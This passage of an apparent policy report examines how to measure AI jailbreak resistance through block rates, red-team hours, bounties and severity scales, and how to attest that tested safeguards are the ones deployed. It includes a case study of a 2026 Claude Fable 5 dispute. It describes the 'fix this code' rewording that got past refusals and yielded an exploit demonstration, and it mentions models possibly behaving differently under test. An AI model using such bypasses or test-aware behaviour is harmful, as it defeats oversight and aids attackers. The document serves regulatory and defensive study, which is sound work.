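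A block rate usually describes a single attempt, and attackers can try again. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), an article on the International AI Safety Report, gives a success rate of about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts at prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an AI system reads. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each would succeed about 6.7% of the time:

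1 − (1 − 0.067)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.5

If each attempt to defeat a safeguard has an independent 7% chance of success, about half of attackers will succeed within ten tries, but a test with one attempt per prompt would measure a 93% block rate. Real attackers learn from failure, so the block rate overstates protection even more.

FAR.AI's results show that a block rate is a poor guide to jailbreak resistance. When FAR.AI sent its chemistry and explosives requests without a jailbreak, all four models refused almost all of them, but the effort needed to develop a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between the models.

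A fixed list of jailbreaks is also easy to game and becomes outdated. OpenAI sensibly reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that Astra resists them, but a high score mainly shows that old attacks no longer work. The uplift model has no term for block rates, so they are more useful as an alarm. If the rate drops sharply after an update, something has probably broken, and the regulator can order a full test.

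### When nobody finds a jailbreak

Suppose a red team works for 3,000 hours and finds no universal jailbreak. The evasion time is then unknown, but the result still limits how easy the safeguards can be to defeat. Let λ be the average number of universal jailbreaks found per hour, and assume that it stays constant and that finds are independent of one another. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is

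e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a team would come away with nothing only 5% of the time:

e<sup>−λ*T*</sup> = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With *T* = 3,000 hours, the bound is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

That is less reassuring for a popular product, which many people might attack. Attackers who together spend 10,000 hours could still find anywhere from zero to about ten universal jailbreaks, and the test cannot narrow this range.

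| Testing hours without a find | Upper bound per hour | Most that 10,000 attacker hours would be expected to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Reducing the last figure to one would take 30,000 hours of testing, or about 15 people working full time for a year. Finding one universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours raises the upper bound only from 0.001 to about 0.0016 an hour, although a press release about a jailbreak would read very differently from one with none to report.

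At a rate of 0.001 an hour, attackers need 1,000 hours on average to find a jailbreak, but about 14% would find one within 150 hours by luck. In the worked example with 200 novices, safeguards that delayed everyone by 1,000 hours would remove all the uplift. But if each novice searches alone at this rate, and those who find nothing do as well as they would without AI, the uplift is about 0.58 successful attacks a year, compared with 3.06 without safeguards. A regulator that enters only the average search time would therefore wrongly report zero uplift.

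FAR.AI applied the same rule to attacks instead of hours. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, for example, the share that would work is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try more than 300 on average. Multiplying the number of tries by the cost of each gives the minimum cost of over $14,000. This minimum rises with the number of attacks FAR.AI runs, even if the safeguards stay the same. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol share the figure because both withstood every attack in a test of the same size, so it doesn't show which is stronger.

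The assumption of a constant rate could be wrong in either direction. Red teamers may try their best ideas first, which would make later hours less productive than early ones. They may also learn how a system behaves and build tools for it, which could make someone's five-hundredth hour more productive than their first. A test in which 100 people spend 30 hours each adds up to 3,000 hours but shows little about one persistent person who spends 800. The bound also assumes that the attackers are no better than the testers, that the grader correctly identifies jailbreaks, and that the developer hasn't changed the system since the test.

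### What spoils a comparison

The testers' skill probably matters most. Among FAR.AI's random attacks, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Grok looked 3.5 times as easy to break. Among the expert attacks, the shares were 77% and 46%, and the ratio fell to about 1.7. Both searches found the same weak points, but the estimated difference between the models depended on who was attacking. One person made all 500 expert attacks, so another expert might well have produced different numbers.

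Pay and motivation also affect the result. Red teamers who work for the developer or own its shares may not want to delay a launch, and anyone can get bored after weeks of finding nothing. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for breaking the safeguards, dropping those who perform far worse than the rest, and forbidding them to hold equity. A regulator comparing two companies' evasion times would have to know that both red teams worked on similar terms.

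Testers who know how the safeguards work will usually defeat them sooner. Clymer and colleagues want red teamers to know at least as much as attackers will, so if a company plans to publish a description of its classifiers, the red team should have it before the test. System settings also affect how much effort is needed. FAR.AI ran most models at or near the highest level of reasoning, the amount of deliberation before an answer, and found that this generally makes them harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI calls this choice conservative, which is right for showing that a model's safeguards are weak but not for estimating risk, because an attacker can choose whichever setting is easiest to break.

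Testers define a universal jailbreak differently. FAR.AI requires it to work on 75% of requests about one kind of threat, while UK AISI looks for one that extracts answers nearly as accurate as those of an unsafeguarded model. The length of testing also limits the evasion time a team can report, since a team that stops after 20 hours cannot report 50 hours.

Any earlier estimate of the effort needed to defeat safeguards can become obsolete as attack methods improve. In February 2026, for example, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

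A regulator can control for much of this by having one team attack every company's system with the same requests, budget and rules. It could also have the team attack an older system whose evasion time was measured earlier. If the team breaks that system in half the time, the team's methods have improved, and the regulator should treat the older figures for other systems as too high.

### Bounty programmes as continuous measurement

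A pre-release test measures the safeguards only as they were when the red team stopped. After release, far more people try to break them, and the developer keeps changing them. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue for as long as the system is on sale, with red teamers spending months looking for ways past the safeguards and following what attackers share online.

One way to measure this effort is a bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders for every jailbreak they report. Participants earn nothing unless they succeed, so they have good reason to try hard, and an open programme attracts people with more varied ideas than a small hired team. Gray Swan (2025) ran a large one-off version with UK AISI for a month that spring. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, for $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per success. That average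 covers many kinds of misbehaviour by AI agents, most of which are presumably far easier to obtain than weapons advice.

A bounty programme produces a count of jailbreaks, but the uplift model takes hours of effort as its input. If nobody claims a prize for six months, the safeguards may be excellent, or the prize may be too small to attract anyone. The rule of three works only if the organizers know how long people searched, so participants would have to log their time, perhaps for a small hourly payment. The number of attempts is a poor substitute for hours because software can make thousands of them unattended.

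Black-market prices for jailbreaks are a second measure of the effort needed to defeat safeguards. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers buy jailbreaks on these markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay. The price is useful even to someone who doesn't buy, because if a working universal jailbreak costs $500, an attacker with $500 needs hardly any time to evade the safeguards, however long the red team took.

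The effort needed to defeat safeguards is harder to measure when the developer updates them during the test. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has discovered. A red teamer with one good jailbreak could get the whole request set answered before the next update, while a real attacker might have use for only three answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after three answered requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. Outside these updates, the developer must not train on the red team's attempts, or the safeguards will become good at stopping the red team in particular. After a large change, the hours people spent attacking the old version are weaker evidence about the new one, so the regulator should not simply add them to the new total.

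Developers run most of these programmes themselves, and a company that wants a flattering figure can offer small prizes or reject claims. Claims also need a severity rating, which was disputed in the case of Claude Fable 5. Government testers can act as a check. UK AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. A regulator could also set the prize itself, have a contractor judge the claims, and require a monthly report of hours searched, jailbreaks found and days taken to fix each one.

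## Rating the severity of a jailbreak: the Fable 5 dispute

When red teams and bounty programmes find a jailbreak, someone has to judge how severe it is. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed so sharply about a single jailbreak that one of the most capable AI models went offline for more than two weeks. They had no common scale for rating severity, and Anthropic has since drafted one.

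### From release to recall

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that Anthropic had set to block many harmless requests about hacking along with harmful ones. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

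Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The security specialist Moussouris, who read their report at Anthropic's request, gives the fullest public description in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, to review for security issues. It refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. In several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that test the repairs. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

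Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. By an Anthropic source's account, officials called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, citing a "national security threat" without details. The Commerce Department sent a letter that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users by about 10 p.m.

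Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique described in the Amazon report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

### What each side argued

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted at the time that the government had not published its order, so its reasons have to be pieced together. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, reports that Reuters obtained the letter, in which Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the administration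 had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* relays this account and a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. It is unclear what evidence they had.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, handles such assessments. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited the "diversion risks now presented" by the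 models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. No official is known to have published a rating of the jailbreak itself.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too small to justify a recall. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, called it a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had turned up a few simple, already known flaws. The company later tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

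The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic judged what the technique had produced, while the administration seems to have worried about what Fable 5 could produce if its safeguards failed. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The output could have been harmless while the ease of getting it was still a warning. The public descriptions of the Amazon report don't establish whether a slightly cleverer request would have brought out the model's more dangerous skills.

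Anthropic's comparison also can't show whether the same request gets more out of Fable 5 than other models offer, because weaker models could find the code flaws described in the report too. To find out, testers would need code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

### What outsiders checked

| Claim | Where it comes from | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| The technique amounted to asking for a repair | Anthropic | Moussouris read the report and agrees |
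| Weaker models can do the same | Anthropic's own tests | No published repeat of the tests is known |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic's own tests | None known |
| The old and new safeguards are extremely strong | CAISI, as reported by Anthropic | CAISI tested both versions |
| Nobody has found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 | Anthropic, as of June 30 | FAR.AI found none in its July tests |

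Moussouris is the best outside source, but Anthropic chose her and gave her the report. She said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter supports Anthropic's general point but is little evidence about this jailbreak, because Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not seen the report.

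The CAISI test is the only known government check of the safeguards from this episode, and *Redeploying Fable 5* reports CAISI's verdict without any figures. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic claims only that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were strong.

The 99% figure is the block rate for only one technique, so it doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find another wording. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same flaws. If Anthropic's comparison is right, attackers lose little when the new classifier blocks them. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users during routine coding.

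A cruder outside measure comes from 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and tests each new model against its catalogue of known ones. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 before the suspension, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The drop suggests that the safeguards had improved, though the suspension cut the Fable 5 test short. The count also weights all jailbreaks equally, whether they produce a rude poem or ransomware. Hall, who writes for a company that sells such tests, blames the government order on a different jailbreak that had spread widely online. Anthropic says the Amazon report triggered the order, and Sacks's account of a trusted partner fits Anthropic's explanation better than Hall's.

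### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic defends its view by distinguishing three kinds of jailbreak. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one behaviour that the classifiers are meant to stop. Universal jailbreaks are the most serious kind. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor.

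The developer decides where the margin ends, and here the boundary depends partly on what other companies' models can do. In Anthropic's published list of what its cyber classifiers should block, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find is "low-risk dual use", where a block counts as part of the margin. Finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find is "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5 should always refuse. The same request can therefore be a minor jailbreak or a harmful one, depending on what other models can find.

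The exploit demonstration in the Amazon report is harder to rate than Anthropic's label suggests. The list puts exploit development in the high-risk category, and Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation. Judged by its output alone, the demonstration looks like a narrow harmful jailbreak. It counts as minor only if the rating also takes into account the comparison with other models.

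"Universal" is no clearer, because Anthropic refers only to "a wide range" of harmful behaviours, while FAR.AI sets a threshold of 75%. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a policy paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, the Fable 5 model card records that UK AISI jailbroke single exchanges within hours and extended the method to longer agentic work within days. Anthropic still maintains that no tester found a universal jailbreak. Both can be true if UK AISI's method covered only a few kinds of request, but an outsider can't tell from the labels whether it did.

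### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic outlined a more detailed measure on June 30 and published a draft a few days later, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The measure, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, covers only hacking. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

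Whoever rates a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of a domain expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
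- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. The skill in question is skill with language models, since capability gain already covers skill in hacking.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

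The scorer adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. Scorers may raise that level but never lower it. They may raise it if the total understates the danger, for example because the jailbreak exposed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, because no fix is in sight, or because it is worse in combination with other open findings. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many hacking tasks rates CJS-4, the top level, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

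The floor stops a developer from arguing a rating down after scoring, but it doesn't protect against low scores. The main weak point is capability gain. If a jailbreak scores 0 there, scoring ends and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the jailbreak is. The Amazon technique used three ordinary words that anyone might type, so it would probably score high on discoverability. But if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, its capability gain is 0 and it would be rated CJS-0.

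Applying the scale in June would have narrowed the dispute to whether the technique gives an attacker anything that other tools don't. A third party with the report and access to the models could have tested that in days.

Adding the scores causes a second problem. A jailbreak that is broad, easy to use and public but adds little capability can reach the same total as one that is narrow, laborious and secret but gives experts a large advantage, even though the two call for different responses. The discretionary increase may correct some of these cases, but it brings back the judgement that the formula was supposed to limit.

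### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used piece of logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken present-day model found the same flaw, the capability gain would be 0 and the jailbreak would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the rating changes because public tools have improved.

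This makes sense for a developer deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but in a risk model every rating eventually goes out of date. A regulator would have to record which tools the scorer compared the jailbreak with, and on what day, then repeat the comparison as new models appear. Otherwise a CJS-3 rating would mean a different level of danger from one year to the next. A jailbreak's rating would normally fall over time, but it could rise if someone found a new use for an old technique.

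The baseline also differs from the uplift model's, which is a world without AI. In the worked example, a model without safeguards adds 3.06 successful attacks a year. If an equally capable rival is already open to everyone, the first model's gain over existing tools is zero, and a jailbreak that removes all its safeguards could rate CJS-0. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so each company could truthfully say its model adds nothing beyond the other's, even though the two together add about three attacks a year.

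Severity ratings would thus be reassuring if every developer's safeguards were weak. A regulator could avoid this by asking for two scores, one against all current tools and one against a fixed baseline without advanced AI. It could use the first to judge whether withdrawing a single model would help, and the second to judge how much risk the whole market creates. It would also have to decide whether to count a rival model's capability as available when people can reach it only by jailbreaking that model.

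### The scale as an input

A level from 0 to 4 doesn't fit into the uplift formula, which takes hours and probabilities. The individual axes are more useful because each relates to a term in the formula.

| Axis | What it informs in the uplift model | What an outsider can test | What takes judgement or private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The chance of success with the model's help | Whether other models and tools do the same tasks | Which tools count as available; what else the model could do without safeguards |
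| Breadth | Whether evasion is a single delay or a delay for every request | How many tasks from a varied set the technique works on | How to choose the set |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker's working time once the technique is known | How long people of known skill take to use it | How skilled real attackers are |
| Discoverability | The evasion time before the first success | Whether the technique is public, and how fast a new red team finds it | Whether attackers already have it |

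Breadth is the easiest axis to measure from outside, because a tester with an account and the technique can try the technique on many tasks. Ease of weaponization takes more work to measure, because the tester has to recruit people and time them, but the tester needs nothing from the developer beyond the technique and access to the model.

The last column matters most for discoverability. A researcher who reports a jailbreak confidentially can't know whether someone else had already found it. Intelligence agencies might know, and so might the developer, which may see other users trying the same thing in its logs. Anthropic requires customer data on Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. If the suspicion about a Chinese-linked group was right, "kept confidential by a trusted reporter" would have been the wrong description of the Amazon technique, and no outside scorer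 could have noticed the error.

Outsiders can partly test capability gain by running the same tasks on other models, as Anthropic did. To find out how much more the jailbreak could unlock, they need the pre-mitigation model or a version close to it. In this case that was Mythos 5, which few people outside Anthropic had.

Other scales weigh the same facts differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a published formula:

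score = 10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.3 × *RT* + 0.3 × *FD*)

*BV* is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique affects, and *BM* is the share of tested models. The other two terms cover how well it adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the output is. A technique that works on every vendor and model gets 4 points out of 10 from *BV* and *BM* alone. On the CJS scale, wide availability can lower the rating, since attackers gain less from a capability they can get from many models. The same jailbreak could therefore rank near the top on one scale and near the bottom on the other. The 0DIN formula is easier for an outsider to repeat, but its result is further from an estimate of harm.

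CNAS proposes four axes of its own: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Only depth, which records whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task by itself, is missing from the draft CJS scale. This omission is serious for hacking, because Mythos stood out for its ability to find several flaws and chain them into an attack without help.

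Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, criticizes the draft for ignoring where the jailbroken model runs. It draws on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years US agencies based their repair deadlines on CVSS scores, which don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed, but the government has since replaced that approach. The omission matters a great deal if officials act on the CJS level alone, but less in a full risk model, where deployment context is a separate input.

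### Who should score

Developers can rate a jailbreak fastest because they have the model, the logs and the staff, but they also gain from a low rating. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* complains that companies grade reported jailbreaks by opaque rubrics, and that reporters often have to sign overly broad confidentiality agreements. A published scale would fix the opacity, but developers would still apply it. Resilient Cyber proposes handing the scale to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, though the author is a founding member of an OWASP project to score AI vulnerabilities.

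CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency rate jailbreaks. They would receive each report, reproduce the jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry, and rate it before anyone chose a response. This would have provided a comparison by someone other than Anthropic, which was missing in June. But government raters have interests too. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the order, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, and a source Axios described as familiar with the administration's thinking complained that Moussouris was a "radical Democrat". CAISI also answers to the Commerce Secretary and would find it hard to contradict him in public.

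A workable arrangement would separate the rating from the decision. CAISI or a similar institute would score the jailbreak on each of the four axes and publish the scores, the date and the list of models it compared, but not the technique. The developer would score the jailbreak independently and have to explain any difference from the institute's scores. The regulator would enter the axis scores in its risk model and decide what to do, under rules that apply to every company. Anthropic has asked for a statutory process of this kind and has promised to share significant jailbreaks and new safeguards with government testers.

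The draft has not become a standard. Anthropic still calls it an early version, and no revision is known as of early October 2026. Moussouris warned in June that any fix "would only weaken the model for defense", and in July she complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding bugs. The CJS scale has no axis for how much a fix hinders defenders. A regulator that demands a fix for every jailbreak above a certain level would therefore need a separate count of the legitimate requests that each fix blocks.

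## Checking that the tested safeguards are the ones in use

An evasion time describes one configuration of a product on the days of the test. The configuration includes the model, its classifiers, their blocking thresholds, the rules that route requests between models, and settings such as reasoning level. A developer can change any of these within hours without telling anyone.

Suppose a red team needs 150 hours to get past a system's safeguards in March. In April, the developer loosens the classifier after customers complain about blocked homework questions, and the evasion time falls to 10 hours. In the worked example of 200 novices, this raises the true uplift from 1.40 to 2.96 successful attacks a year, but the regulator's estimate stays at 1.40 because nobody has repeated the test.

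Many such changes have ordinary commercial reasons. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that companies can save money by serving a smaller model than the one advertised, or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. A busy company may also send requests to whichever version has spare capacity. These swaps can weaken safety behaviour even if nobody intends it.

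Customers also choose some of the safeguard settings. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, reports that Google's cloud platform lets customers set the blocking threshold for four categories of harm, and that Amazon sells its filter as a separate layer that customers configure. Several configurations of one model can therefore be in use at the same time, and a red team may have tested only one of them.

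A dishonest company could go further, as Volkswagen did. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of fitting diesel cars with software that switched on the full pollution controls only when it detected an emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Cai and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI version in which a company compares incoming prompts with known test questions, sends the matches to the genuine model, and sends the rest to a cheaper one.

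### How a chip attests to its software

Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area inside a processor that is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint data, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing".

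Attestation has five steps:

1. The operator loads a program into the TEE.
2. The hardware computes the program's digital fingerprint, or hash, which comes out completely different if anyone changes even one letter of the code. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
3. The program can add data of its own, such as a hash of a user's request and the answer, to tie the statement to that exchange.
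4. The hardware signs the measurement and the added data with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.
5. A verifier, who may be a regulator, an auditor or a user, checks the signature against the manufacturer's published key and compares the measurement with the expected one.

If the program is public, anyone can compute the expected measurement. For a closed product, the regulator could record the measurement of the configuration the red team attacked, then request new attestations at random times. As long as these match the recorded measurement, the red team's evasion time still applies to the running software.

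The measurement has to cover everything that affects the safeguards. For example, a developer could change only the classifier's blocking threshold, and a hash of the model's weights would not reveal it. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) therefore proposes separate hashes for the model, the rules that filter and select its answers, and the serving code, with a time stamp and a signed log of every change. The paper describes a design but no working system.

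Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so comparing hashes would not have exposed its emissions cheating. Ruling out that kind of cheating requires checking the code for rules that treat test accounts differently. A skilled reviewer could do this for routing code, but nobody can reliably check whether the model itself has learned to behave differently when a request looks like a test.

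### What two prototypes prove

Researchers have built working systems for two uses of attestation. Attestable Audits, from computer scientists at Cambridge, links a test result to the model that produced it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for showing that a particular guardrail, a program that checks an AI agent's messages and actions, handled a particular answer.

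| | Attestable Audits | Proof-of-Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | This model got this score on this test, and this answer came from the same model | This answer passed through this public guardrail program |
| Who can check it | Users and regulators, with the help of a public log | Any user, in about 5 milliseconds |
| What stays secret | The model's weights and the test questions | The developer's agent, including its instructions |
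| Measured cost | About 48 times the price of running on a graphics chip, at about 1% of the speed | Answers take 25–38% longer, on a server that costs 18.5 times as much per hour |
| Main gaps | Flaws in the hardware; a score for a compressed model may not fit the full one | A weak guardrail; a developer who jailbreaks it; outside services that the program relies on |

In Attestable Audits, the auditor sends an encrypted test into a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the developer sends in the model's encrypted weights. The TEE runs the test, produces a single score, signs it together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the result. When a user later opens a session, another TEE checks that the loaded model has the same hash as the audited one. It stops if the hashes differ and otherwise signs each answer.

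This arrangement makes it easier to keep a test both private and repeatable. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train on them, and the auditor never sees the weights, yet a second auditor could rerun the same test. The method suits automated tests that produce a result such as a block rate, but weeks of improvised red-teaming can't easily be put into a sealed program. For red-team results, the regulator could still publish the hash of the attacked configuration next to the evasion time.

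Schnabl and colleagues ran the prototype on ordinary processors at Amazon, using a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 500 prompts for each of three tests. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. They report a cost 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but their price table shows that this figure is for an ordinary processor without a TEE. With the TEE, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on a graphics chip.

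Most of that gap comes from the processor rather than attestation. The team expects roughly 5 times the cost once the system runs on graphics chips with TEEs, and measurements by Cai and colleagues suggest the cost may be lower still. They ran a model of similar size on one such chip, Nvidia's H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by less than 3% and the wait for the first word rose by 16%. With a single request, output fell by about 15%. But the largest models run across many chips, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that TEEs did not yet support several graphics chips at once.

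Memory limits also forced the Cambridge team to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the fuller version on the graphics chip. The protocol lets a developer deploy the full model based on an audit of the compressed one, which is risky because their safeguards may differ. The two versions produced toxic answers at similar rates (2.4% and 2.6%), but nobody measured whether they resist jailbreaks equally well.

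The remaining risk is in the hardware, which Amazon supplies in this case. Researchers have broken several kinds of confidential computing by observing side effects of encryption, sending malicious interrupts and tampering with memory addresses. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the model's weights and the test questions.

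Proof-of-Guardrail works on live answers. A public wrapper program with the guardrail built in starts inside the TEE, and the developer then loads its private agent. Every request, answer and tool call must pass through the wrapper. Jin and colleagues tested the system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tools and answer messages on chat services. They tried changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the attestation and the text of an answer, and the check caught all 210 attempts.

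Creating each attestation took only a tenth of a second. The 18.5-fold cost is the ratio between the price of a server at $0.192 an hour and one at $0.0104, the kind a hobbyist might rent. The extra memory would probably matter much less to a large developer, whose spending goes mostly to running the model.

One of the prototype's guardrails relies on Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta publishes, but the classifier ran at an outside company, OpenRouter, rather than inside the TEE. The attestation shows that the program sent each message to OpenRouter, but not which model replied, so the verifier can't tell whether someone has swapped the model. A regulator would need to close this gap, which would require running the classifier and its threshold in a TEE.

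In the chat version, the signed data also covers only the answer, not the user's question, so someone could pass off a genuine answer to one question as the reply to another.

### Proof that a guardrail ran is not proof that it works

Jin and colleagues' attestation system can show that a filter ran on every answer, but they warn developers not to advertise it as proof of safety. In their figures for a public set of conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. An attestation that this filter ran would be accurate even though the filter missed 46% of the unsafe content.

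The guardrail's code has to be public so that users can compute the expected hash. A malicious developer can therefore test wording against it in private until some gets through, then present a valid proof with each misleading answer. An agent that can run commands inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) might also switch the guardrail off, unless the wrapper prevents this. Jin and colleagues recommend loading only text instructions from the developer, not executable code.

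Attestation of AI agents in general has the same limit. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity* that a certificate for a running program shows that a trusted process is running but doesn't guarantee what the process will do next. They also point out that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, gives no cryptographic assurance that the deployed model is the one described. Attestation could supply that assurance, but the description could still be wrong.

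Attestation is not a separate term in the uplift model. It only confirms that a measured value applies to the deployed product. If a red team defeated the safeguards in ten minutes, an attacker will need about ten minutes against the attested version too. Attack methods improve, so a regulator would still have to repeat the red-team test even if every hash matched.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

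A zero-knowledge proof of inference would remove the need to trust a hardware manufacturer. The company would attach a mathematical proof to an answer, showing that a model with a particular fingerprint produced the answer from a particular request. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the model's weights.

The obstacle is the time and computing that proofs require. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier. Methods have improved since then, and researchers have produced proofs for small models, but Ansari wrote in September 2026 that for the largest models the extra time and computing were still orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable. Even a fast proof would have the same limit as a TEE, because it would show which model answered but not whether its safeguards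 are any good.

### Testing the served model from outside

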